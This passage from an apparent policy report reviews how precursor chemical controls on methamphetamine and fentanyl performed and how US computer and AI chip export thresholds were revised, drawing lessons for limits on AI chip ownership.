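Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol didn't fall, so a general change in treatment services is an unlikely explanation. The study ended soon after the ban took effect (Medical Xpress, 2010), so it could measure only the first months of any response. The ban also came after the closure had cut supply, so there was less supply left for it to reduce.

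Assessments by the US Department of Justice support the timing. The department found that methamphetamine became harder to get in many American cities from early 2007, while prices rose and purity fell. It later reported that Mexican traffickers had adapted by late 2008, using new smuggling routes, unlisted chemicals and other production methods.

One of Cunningham's later studies claimed a much longer effect. The share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year reportedly fell by 35 per cent after the 2007 closure and, despite a partial recovery in 2013, was still lower when the data ended in 2014. That is hard to reconcile with traffickers having solved their supply problem by late 2008. The explanation may partly be that the replacement drug was weaker at first. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) found that less potent types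 had spread in the United States.

The same study counts January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its controls, as the start of a separate measure, and credits that decision with a 62 per cent fall in the share of police samples containing the most potent form. Two related studies date the change from November 2005, when the import limits began. Giommoni found no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but the inconsistency is a problem because a researcher who can choose the start date has a better chance of finding an effect. He recommends that future studies register their plans in advance.

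### Production that crossed borders

American producers also got pseudoephedrine from Canada. The DEA testified in July 2003 that Canadian suppliers had taken over part of the illegal trade in the United States after police operations there had cut it. Canada tightened its rules in three steps during 2003 and 2004. The purity of American methamphetamine rose by 16 percentage points after the first step and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20 per cent after the second step and again after the third.

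The researchers suggested that large producers with better methods had replaced small ones. That would explain the rise in purity, but Giommoni points out that other research found that the number of Canadian sellers and exporters grew over the period. Three similar rules within a year also shouldn't have had such different effects. The Canadian results may be too noisy to support firm conclusions about the law.

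In the Czech Republic, tighter pharmacy rules on medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009 reduced neither arrests nor hospital admissions for methamphetamine poisoning. Organised groups brought in the medicines from neighbouring countries that hadn't tightened their rules. Queensland's Project STOP, an electronic log of pseudoephedrine sales much like the American one, produced inconsistent results, partly because methamphetamine also came from elsewhere. However, treatment admissions there fell for more than two years after Australia restricted the medicines further in 2006. Small laboratories may have supplied more of the Australian market, so limits on small buyers would have mattered more.

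### Large suppliers and small buyers

McKetin, Sutherland and colleagues published the first systematic review, *A systematic review of methamphetamine precursor regulations*, in 2011. It covered ten studies of 15 measures. They found some of the largest effects after the closure of dishonest companies, and linked most failures to other sources of precursors or to imports of the finished drug. Giommoni and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies and 37 measures, and counted 14 of the measures as effective.

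| Type of measure | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a supplier | 2 | 2 |
| Rules on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Rules on retail sales | 25 | 7 |

The table applies a lenient standard to retail rules, because a measure could count as effective even if all it did was reduce the number of small laboratories. The table may also make closures look more effective than they usually are, since it includes only two, and researchers probably studied those because something dramatic had happened.

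How long a limit reduces supply depends on how easily producers can adapt. Methamphetamine producers can move to another country or change their method, and in most of the studies methamphetamine shortages lasted from four months to about two years. Heroin and cocaine producers depend on crops that grow in particular regions and have fewer substitutes for their chemicals, which could explain why disruptions to their supply lasted longer. For AI chips, it would depend on whether another country would sell them and how quickly developers could make do with fewer.

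None of the 26 studies looked closely at enforcement, so it is unclear whether the wholesale rules worked because honest companies obeyed them or because inspectors used them to shut down dishonest ones. In seven of the studies, the reviewers saw a high risk that some other event had affected the results. The most recent measure in the review dates from 2010.

### What lawful buyers paid

Researchers have paid far less attention to how the controls affect people who buy cold medicine to treat a cold. Dobkin and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had fully measured the burden on shops and consumers, and the outcomes in the 2025 review all concern illegal drugs and crime. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* addressed part of this gap with a choice experiment, which infers how much money would compensate people for a restriction. In 2024, Giommoni still called for research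 on whether the controls make lawful products scarcer or more expensive.

Without those figures, it's hard to say whether the pharmacy limits were worthwhile. They reduced the number of home laboratories, which can catch fire and leave toxic waste. But every lawful customer had to go through the identity check, and methamphetamine use stayed about the same.

### Fentanyl and the market today

A much larger test may have begun in 2023. Annual deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a major supply disruption caused much of the fall, and that Chinese action against precursors may have led to the disruption.

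Researchers combined American and Canadian government data with posts on Reddit, where mentions of fentanyl shortages jumped in mid-2023. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, although its drug policies are very different, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This makes American policing or treatment a less likely cause. It doesn't show that Chinese controls were the cause, because anything else that affected both countries would produce the same pattern.

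The University of Maryland, where two of the researchers work, called precursor restrictions in China the most likely reason for the shortage, while the paper said only "possibly". Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists other explanations for the fall in deaths, including services that make drug use safer and the deaths of many of the people at highest risk. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, draws parallels between overdose deaths, Covid-19 and homicide. If the same social disruption drove all three, chemical controls would explain less of the fall in overdose deaths.

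Overdose deaths from all drugs have continued to fall, from 81,313 in 2024 to a provisional 69,973 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026). Methamphetamine is still widely available after more than three decades of precursor controls. Seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500 per cent between 2008 and 2023, and *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* describes lower prices and a stronger drug in the region. China has again tightened its export controls on fentanyl precursors, but *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply* (Martinez, 2026) reports that unlisted chemicals have weakened their effect in Mexico.

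## How were chemical schedules revised when producers turned to substitutes?

Governments usually revised their lists of controlled precursors by adding one chemical at a time, and illegal producers often had a substitute ready before the new listing took effect. Early substitutes were mostly ordinary products, such as the pseudoephedrine tablets that replaced ephedrine in the 1990s. Since about 2010, many have been chemicals developed only to avoid the lists. Governments have tried to catch up by listing whole families of chemicals, circulating watch lists and imposing legal duties that also cover unlisted chemicals.

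### Designer precursors

INCB's *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2019) defines a designer precursor as a close relative of a controlled chemical, made specifically to get around the controls. It usually has no recognised lawful use. Illegal producers can convert many designer precursors back into the controlled chemicals.

Designer precursors are a bigger problem for the 1988 UN convention than ordinary substitutes, because the convention relies on monitoring lawful trade. They have no regular lawful trade, so officials have no normal orders against which to judge a new one, and few honest suppliers could report an unusual order. INCB describes the number of possible substitutes as almost infinite.

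BMK, a fragrance and flavouring ingredient that amphetamine producers also use, has been under the EU's strictest controls since the 1990s. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), producers responded by switching to a related chemical, APAAN, which the EU listed in late 2013. Seizures of APAAN then dropped sharply, but by 2018 producers had moved to APAA. They expected the EU to list that too and quickly turned to a third substitute, MAPA. The EU listed APAA and MAPA in 2020, EAPA in 2022 and DEPAPD in 2023.

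The table gives the amounts of key precursors that European authorities seized in selected years. Key precursors are the chemicals that form the core of a drug's molecule.

| Year | Designer precursors | Traditional precursors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53 tonnes | 37 tonnes |
| 2015 | 7 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| 2018 | 70 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| 2021 | 17 tonnes | 7 tonnes |
| 2023 | 131 tonnes | 14 tonnes |

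Seizures of designer precursors fell after the listings of 2013 and 2020, then rose above their earlier peak. The listings may not explain all of the first fall, because seizures of traditional precursors also fell by about 90 per cent between 2013 and 2014. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look and whether the law lets them seize unlisted chemicals. But the rise to 2023 is too large to dismiss. Designer precursors made up about 90 per cent of that year's total.

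The same shift is visible worldwide. Governments reported more than 500 incidents through a secure INCB system in the year to November 2024, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). The incidents involved 147 chemicals, only 18 of them under international control.

A rule that named particular chip models would have a similar gap each time a manufacturer released a new model, although designing a new chip takes much longer than finding a new chemical.

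### The United Nations procedure

Adding a chemical to the convention takes five steps under Article 12:

1. A government or INCB notifies the UN Secretary-General that a chemical may need international control, and supplies the evidence.
2. The Secretary-General forwards the notification to the other governments, which can comment and send further information.
3. INCB assesses whether illegal producers use the chemical frequently and whether the resulting drug problem is serious enough to justify international action. It must also consider the chemical's lawful uses, and how easily lawful users and illegal producers could each switch to something else.
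4. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, votes on the listing. Approval requires two-thirds of the members, or 36 votes. The Commission has to accept INCB's scientific findings but can also weigh other factors.
5. The Secretary-General communicates the decision to governments, and the listing takes full effect 180 days later. Governments also have 180 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

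The convention sets no deadline for any step before the vote. The Commission normally votes on listings at its main session each March, so a proposal that isn't ready by then may have to wait another year.

Listings can also take more than 180 days after the vote to take effect. In 2024 the Commission voted on 19 March to list 18 precursors, and the listings took effect on 3 December, more than eight months later. The 180 days start with the Secretary-General's communication. Counting back from 3 December puts that communication in early June, about eleven weeks after the vote.

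Governments must then change their own laws, and some do so late. Three fentanyl precursors came under international control in November 2022. Argentina added them to its national list a year later, and China did so only in 2024. Customs officers may wait even longer for a way to identify newly listed chemicals in shipping records. INCB has asked the World Customs Organization for a separate customs code for each of the 18 chemicals, but the next edition of the international codes isn't due until 2028. Until then, countries can adopt temporary codes.

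The next table gives approximate delays for four relatives of BMK. The UN column shows the year in which international control took effect.

| Chemical | Known illegal use | EU listing | UN listing | Delay before UN listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAAN | About 2010 | 2013 | 2014 | About 4 years |
| APAA | By 2018 | 2020 | 2019 | At least 1 year |
| MAPA | By 2018 | 2020 | 2020 | At least 2 years |
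| BMK methyl glycidate | By 2018 | 2020 | 2024 | At least 6 years |

The date for APAAN is the Commission's estimate of when designer precursors first appeared. The other delays are minimums, because producers may have started using the chemicals well before 2018. INCB reports that APAA began to appear after APAAN came under international control in 2014, so the actual delay for APAA could have been almost five years.

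The EU can list a chemical without waiting for the UN, but its procedure is also slow. The Commission must invite public comments, notify trading partners, and give the European Parliament and the member states two months to object. The Commission estimates that publishing a new listing can easily take a year, which is longer than producers need to develop another substitute.

A recent listing followed a similar timetable. In 2025 the EU Drugs Agency carried out its first assessments of precursors, which led to controls on nine chemicals (EUDA, 2026). Eight of them are precursors of synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. The European Commission imposed the controls through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026), which is dated 9 February 2026 but didn't apply until 18 September. Four months of that delay gave industry time to adapt, but the delay also gave drug producers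 plenty of warning.

### Listing whole families

Regulators can shorten the delay by listing a chemical's close relatives before producers start using them. In 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted a resolution that encouraged governments to do this in their national laws. INCB welcomed the resolution as a way to stop producers from switching to another closely related chemical after each listing.

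In March 2024, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added 18 precursors to the international list, 16 of which belonged to two families of designer precursors. The list had grown from 12 chemicals to 26 in its first thirty years, and it reached 51 by the end of 2024.

According to the European Commission, most of the newly listed family members had never been found anywhere. They therefore didn't meet the convention's requirement for evidence that illegal producers used them, but every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs still voted for the listing. This unanimity makes a legal challenge unlikely. Agreement may be harder to reach on a family that includes commercially useful chemicals, because some governments would have an industry to protect.

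The UN version still names each chemical, which makes the rule clear to companies and courts but leaves out related chemicals that nobody thought to list. China uses broader wording that covers every member of three such families in one class of compounds, including some the UN hasn't listed. Canada's rule on one fentanyl precursor is broader still, because it covers the chemical's "derivatives and analogues".

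Broader wording leaves fewer gaps, but it is harder to follow. A small company may need a specialist to work out whether its product belongs to a controlled family, and a customs officer can't simply look up the name on the label. To help, INCB has compiled a list of specific chemicals that fall within its own broad definitions and sent it to national authorities.

Listing a chemical that has no lawful trade should cost businesses little. The main exception is research, because a company or university may want to study a chemical that nobody sells commercially. When the Commission asked European companies about their work with the most strictly controlled precursors, nearly a third of those that answered said they did research and development. Several businesses said that the spread of designer precursors had made research on new chemicals more difficult and expensive by restricting access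 to certain substances. Listing a broad family of chemicals could make this worse unless small amounts for research were exempt.

### Surveillance lists and voluntary notices

Since 1998, INCB has kept a second, informal list called the limited international special surveillance list. It covers chemicals that illegal producers are known to use but the convention doesn't control. National authorities receive the list and ask companies to watch for suspicious orders. By 2018 it contained 53 individual chemicals, about twice as many as the convention controlled at the time.

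INCB can update this list without a vote or a waiting period. In 2013 it added general definitions that cover common relatives of controlled precursors, eleven years before the UN listed any families. In 2024 it added precursors of newly controlled drugs and substances that producers mix into the finished product. The list also marks chemicals with no recognised lawful use, so officials can treat orders for them differently from orders for common industrial products.

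However, companies have no legal duty to act on the list, and many never see it. The EU has its own voluntary monitoring list, which national authorities share only with businesses they trust. Secrecy helps because producers could learn about possible substitutes from a public list. But the European Commission found that it also leaves out companies that deal in unlisted chemicals, which may be the ones that need the warning.

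Since October 2022, governments have also been able to use a voluntary system, PEN Online Light, to notify an importing country of a planned shipment of an unlisted chemical. By late 2024, authorities in 15 exporting countries were sending these notices, while 145 countries regularly used the main system for listed chemicals. China has gone further with some unlisted chemicals, requiring a letter of non-objection before they can be exported to certain countries. In May 2024 it extended this requirement to 24 more chemicals.

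Full listing still gives governments a stronger tool. INCB reports that authorities used the main system to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, enough to make up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl (Mishra, 2026, *UN drug alert stops shipment*). The chemical was one of 18 that the UN voted to list in 2024. Authorities stopped the shipment in March 2025, about three months after the listing took effect, according to UN Ukraine. A voluntary notice might have caught it earlier, but only if the exporting country had chosen to send one.

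### National action before a UN listing

Article 24 of the convention allows governments to adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires. About 50 countries control at least one chemical that isn't on the UN list, according to INCB.

Governments can list a substitute fairly quickly. Argentina's federal police identified a new precursor, MMDPPA, in February 2023, and the government listed it that November. The Netherlands applies the EU rules and also bans certain designer precursors through a national list. Britain extended its licensing requirements and criminal offences to more precursors in 2026 (UK Government, *Circular 003/2026*, 2026).

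A country that acts alone can prosecute people inside its borders but has little control over suppliers elsewhere. BMK methyl glycidate remained widely available in Europe after the EU listed it in 2020. The European Commission attributes this to the lack of an international listing. Police in a country that hasn't listed a chemical may also have no legal grounds to stop a shipment, even if the destination country asks them to.

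The patchwork creates problems inside the EU as well. Of the key precursors that authorities seized in 2023, 40 per cent were stopped at an EU border outside the country of destination. The Commission takes this as a sign that traffickers choose the weakest entry point. Its interviews with European investigators support that explanation, though traffickers could also have chosen those routes for convenience. Lawful companies that operate in several countries have to adapt their paperwork to each one.

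### Catch-all duties

A catch-all rule covers any chemical, listed or not, that someone has reason to suspect will go to an illegal laboratory. In principle, the rule never goes out of date, because it depends on the purpose of a sale rather than the product's name.

Article 13 of the 1988 convention requires governments to act against trade in "materials and equipment" for illegal drug production, and INCB argues that these could include unlisted chemicals. Article 3 makes it a crime to manufacture, transport or distribute such materials for that purpose. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew what the materials were for, which can be difficult if the shipment has passed through several companies or carries a false label.

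The EU's own catch-all clause has worked poorly. It allows member states to give their authorities powers over suspicious deals in unlisted chemicals but doesn't require them to, and only a few have done so. Officials in those countries often struggle to find enough evidence to intervene. Under the regulation on external trade, authorities can prohibit the import or export of a suspicious shipment but can't seize it, so a trafficker can keep the goods and try again.

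Catch-all rules rely on companies to report suspicious orders, but companies rarely do so even for listed chemicals. In 2023, 16 member states received 324 reports, about two-thirds of them in three countries. Seven other countries received none. That year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors that had come from lawful trade. One seizure doesn't necessarily correspond to one suspicious order, but the gap suggests that suppliers missed or ignored many warning signs.

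Vague duties can also be unfair to honest firms. An honest firm may turn away a legitimate customer because it can't tell what counts as suspicious, while a less careful competitor makes the sale and later says it noticed nothing unusual. Clear guidance would reduce this problem, but the EU gives its guidelines on suspicious orders only to trusted businesses. A seller of AI chips would find a catch-all duty just as hard to follow without a description of the orders it should report.

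All of these controls also depend on border officers and police being able to identify a chemical, and even a very broad law does little if they can't. New designer precursors often have no standard name, customs code or number in the main chemical registers. Police carry handheld scanners that compare a sample with a library of known chemicals, but a new chemical won't be in the library. Of the 53 respondents to a public consultation by the Commission, 38 called identification a major or moderate problem.

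### The EU's new approach

In 2019 INCB suggested creating a separate category for chemicals with no recognised lawful use. Governments could then seize them without having to monitor a lawful trade that barely exists. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to replace the EU's two precursor regulations would similarly put designer precursors in their own category and create faster ways to add chemicals to it.

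Substances in the new category would be banned, with limited exceptions for research and innovation. According to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*, authorities would also have to report significant seizures in real time, which could help other countries notice a new substitute sooner. Traditional precursors would still be subject to licensing and registration, but a central electronic system would replace much of the paperwork.

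This division makes sense because a ban on a chemical that almost nobody uses lawfully can be broad without disrupting much trade, while a similar ban on acetone would stop ordinary industrial work. The success of a broad ban would still depend on how quickly officials can identify new chemicals and how easily researchers can get an exception.

Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the proposal's final text on 13 November 2026, according to *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* from BILL, an automated tracker of legislation. Most of the regulation would apply three years after it enters into force, so 2030 at the earliest. The Commission's own evaluation had found in 2020 that the existing rules were inadequate against designer precursors.

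## How did earlier limits on computers keep pace with faster hardware?

The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful computers since the early Cold War. As computers got faster, it updated the restrictions mainly by loosening them. Between 1993 and 2002, the speed at which a computer needed an export licence for China or Russia rose almost a thousandfold. The rules on AI chips, which began in 2022, have been both tightened and loosened. Hardware would keep improving under a limit on ownership too, but raising the limit to match would often defeat its purpose.

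### From named machines to a speed threshold

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control their exports jointly. For the first seven years they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the American government. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate this rating from a machine's hardware without running any programs on it, so they could apply the threshold to a new model as soon as it appeared.

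The threshold soon covered machines that few people would have called supercomputers. Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers use, required supercomputer safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit.

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The threshold mattered most for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table gives the level above which civilian buyers in tier 3 countries needed a licence. The figures up to 2002 come mostly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson,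 2006). WT stands for weighted teraflops, the unit that replaced MTOPS in 2006.

| Date | Level | Multiple of the previous level in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 |
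| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | New unit |
| June 2011 | 1.5 WT | 2.0 |
| Before March 2023 | 29 WT | 19 (several steps) |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | 2.4 |

The level was still 195 MTOPS at the end of 1993, so it rose 974-fold in the eight years to January 2002. On average, it grew about 2.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every ten months. From 2006 to 2023 it rose 93-fold, or about 31 per cent a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

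The government kept the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then raised it five times in the next two and a half. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense, and had recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year.

The 1996 increase also reduced the number of sales that officials examined. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

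### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues also proposed a method for choosing the threshold. It has to be higher than the speed of computers too common to control, and lower than the speed that dangerous uses require.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control or that a hostile country already has. To judge whether governments could control a computer model, the study considered its size, its price, the number sold, the sales channels and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. It assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its release, because by then a successful model has a large market and its maker may not know where customers have sent their old machines.

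The upper bound is the least computing power needed for any dangerous use above the lower bound. The researchers asked people who ran military programs to name the smallest machine that could do the work, then looked up its MTOPS rating.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was estimated at about 4,200 MTOPS. Several military research projects, including work on acoustic sensors and radar, needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group of uses, including military weather forecasting, needed about 10,000 or more. Any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 would therefore have passed the test. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3.

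The researchers expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before 2000. Once it passed 7,000, export controls could no longer prevent the first group of uses. At best, a government could raise the threshold and prevent the second group. The test fails completely when no dangerous use remains above the lower bound. It also fails if people can assemble uncontrolled parts into machines almost as fast as the best ones on sale, which leaves no room for a threshold.

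The lower and upper bounds tend to converge. Faster consumer hardware raises the lower bound, and better algorithms lower the upper bound by reducing the computing power a task needs. Goodman and colleagues noted that scientists with poor hardware are often said to compensate by developing better methods, which would lower the upper bound further. New uses that need more power can reopen the gap, but only if they are dangerous enough to justify controls. By 1995, uncontrollable machines could already run the basic calculations for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, two of the original reasons for the controls.

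A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. High-performance computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting harder to find one that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

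The lower bound rested partly on judgement. GAO criticised the 1995 study for calling computers uncontrollable without giving evidence or estimating what controlling them would cost. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The government had set a separate threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in those countries, well below the study's lower bound, and officials couldn't explain how they had chosen it.

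### What the official justifications left out

A law of November 1997 required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the limit. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, all significant military uses of those computers, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress was therefore asking for evidence about both bounds in the 1995 study.

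The US president's first report on computer export limits, in July 1999, concluded that computers at every speed had significant military uses. According to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), the government therefore set the new limits according to which computers were too widely available to control. It acknowledged that uses such as advanced aircraft design would otherwise have justified keeping controls on the computers it was releasing from them.

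Another problem was that the threshold applied to single machines, while buyers could link many small ones into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence threshold was 28,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had a cluster. Clusters were harder to operate than single supercomputers, and experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that running one without the right software took a lot of manual work. But a limit on each machine could no longer stop a determined buyer from accumulating a large amount of computing power.

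GAO also found that the president's August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new level. The missing information was in a study the government had sponsored. Officials and computer companies told GAO that MTOPS was out of date, partly because it ignored how quickly a machine could move data. A month later, the government raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS, citing clusters as one reason.

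The increase to 190,000 MTOPS depended on a forecast. In December 2001 the president told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about that speed, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's auditors contacted the ten companies named as makers of these servers, and *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was producing them by May 2002. The other companies planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make them.

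The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase and told officials that foreign competitors would otherwise take the market. Commerce Department officials said they hadn't formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. The government also raised the threshold without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of exporting countries. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder.

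The State Department argued that these flaws didn't change the main conclusion, because countries could build clusters anyway. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. So Congress received no agreed account of what the old threshold had still prevented.

### The new unit of 2006

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The new formula takes each processor's maximum speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by a weight. The results for all the processors are then added together:

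APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A computer made of non-vector processors reached the first threshold, 0.75 WT, at a peak of 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 0.83 trillion for a vector machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, chose the weights to approximate how the two types performed on real programs. MTOPS had also counted operations on short numbers, which could overstate the usefulness of cheap processors for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

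The change of unit made it harder to see how far the government had loosened the rules. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) looked at 29 computers that the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would not have needed a licence. GAO couldn't work out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the alternatives, because they hadn't recorded how they reached that figure. The president's report again did not adequately assess military uses.

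The Commerce and Defense Departments rejected much of this criticism. They said an interagency group had compared data from government, industry and intelligence sources, and had checked a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers against its own tests. The Defense Department also said it was impractical to study every military use when the technology was changing so quickly. Its concern about the workload was reasonable, but officials hadn't told Congress they couldn't meet the legal requirement or asked it to change the law.

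Later increases mostly followed ordinary commercial servers. By the early 2020s, servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the 29-WT limit, and banks and hospitals wanted more of them. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit to 70 WT, which they thought would leave room for a few years' growth, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the increase only kept pace with the hardware.

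International agreement slowed these revisions. The members agreed on the 70-WT level in December 2021, but it took effect in the United States 15 months later. The 2011 increase had taken 18 months. Thresholds elsewhere in the rules could also become outdated. One section still referred to 500 MTOPS years after the main threshold had passed that level, because officials had repeatedly overlooked the reference.

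### Chips designed to fit the rules

APP counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The United States therefore introduced a separate control on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it had what the rules now call a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

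A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA could make a lawful version by changing the chip to avoid one of them. It reduced the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which needed no licence even though its TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold.

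The government closed this gap a year later by replacing the old criteria with simpler ones, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a licence, regardless of link speed. The government also added a measure of performance density, which divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small chips that were each below the limit. Some chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 came under lighter controls.

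NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 per cent below 2,400. It calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the government wrote to NVIDIA to require a licence for the H20, without first changing the published thresholds, then reversed its position in July. A letter to one company can close a gap much sooner than a new regulation, but other companies may not know what standard the government will apply to them.

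These redesigns resemble the designer precursors that drug producers developed to avoid lists of controlled chemicals. But the redesigned chips were legal and NVIDIA sold them openly, so the government knew exactly which chips its rules had failed to cover. The chips it had allowed in the meantime stayed in China and kept working.

### Caps on countries and on shares of sales

A threshold for each chip doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can accumulate. The Biden administration tried to add limits on totals in its last week, in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion left about 18 close allies without a cap, kept the restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set a cap for most of the rest of the world. The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Approved data-centre companies could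 import more, and small orders were exempt.

Because the cap was set in TPP, a country could import fewer chips as they became faster. A cap that allowed 50,000 H100s would have allowed about 22,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The cap therefore adjusted automatically for faster hardware, but not for better algorithms, which would have let each country do more with the same total TPP.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework, so the rule was never tested. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in its second tier.

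In January 2026 the administration set its own volume limit, tied to the American market. Until then the government had generally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now began considering applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. NVIDIA's H200 qualified for this review, but the B200 did not. The total TPP of a chip model shipped to China could not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers. For example, a company that supplied 600,000 H200s in the United States could send up to 300,000 to China, subject to the other licence conditions.

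A proportional cap like this doesn't need a new number each year. But it rises with American demand, so it can't guarantee that the buyer stays below any particular level of capability. It also counts each model separately, so if American customers bought a million of each of two eligible models, Chinese customers could receive half a million of each. The rule helps preserve an American lead in those chips and gives American buyers some protection against shortages, but 300,000 H200s would still be more than enough to train a very large model. The 21,000 ceiling is fixed, so it will become outdated like the earlier ones.

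### Why an ownership limit can't simply follow the hardware

Export controls on computers were mainly intended to keep the United States ahead. Once American laboratories had faster machines, the government could let other countries buy the older ones and still preserve much of its lead. It gave a similar reason for raising the limit in 2011, that the new level would maintain control of leading-edge computers while releasing older ones (*Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Federal Register, 2011).

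A limit meant to prevent a dangerous capability can't be raised just because faster computers have become common. Suppose 10,000 H100s are enough to train an AI system that a government considers too dangerous for private owners to build. They will still be enough in five years, when many more people can afford them, and better algorithms may have reduced the number needed to 2,000. Raising the limit to 50,000 because clusters that size had become common would permit what the limit was supposed to prevent. The limit would have to stay at 10,000 or fall, even as faster chips brought more owners above it.

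In 2006, the Defense Department argued that many of the computers already exported were becoming obsolete, because computers last only three to six years. GAO replied that a machine the American government no longer finds useful could still have military value for another country. GAO's argument applies even more strongly to a limit based on danger, because a competitor's faster cluster doesn't make an old one less capable.

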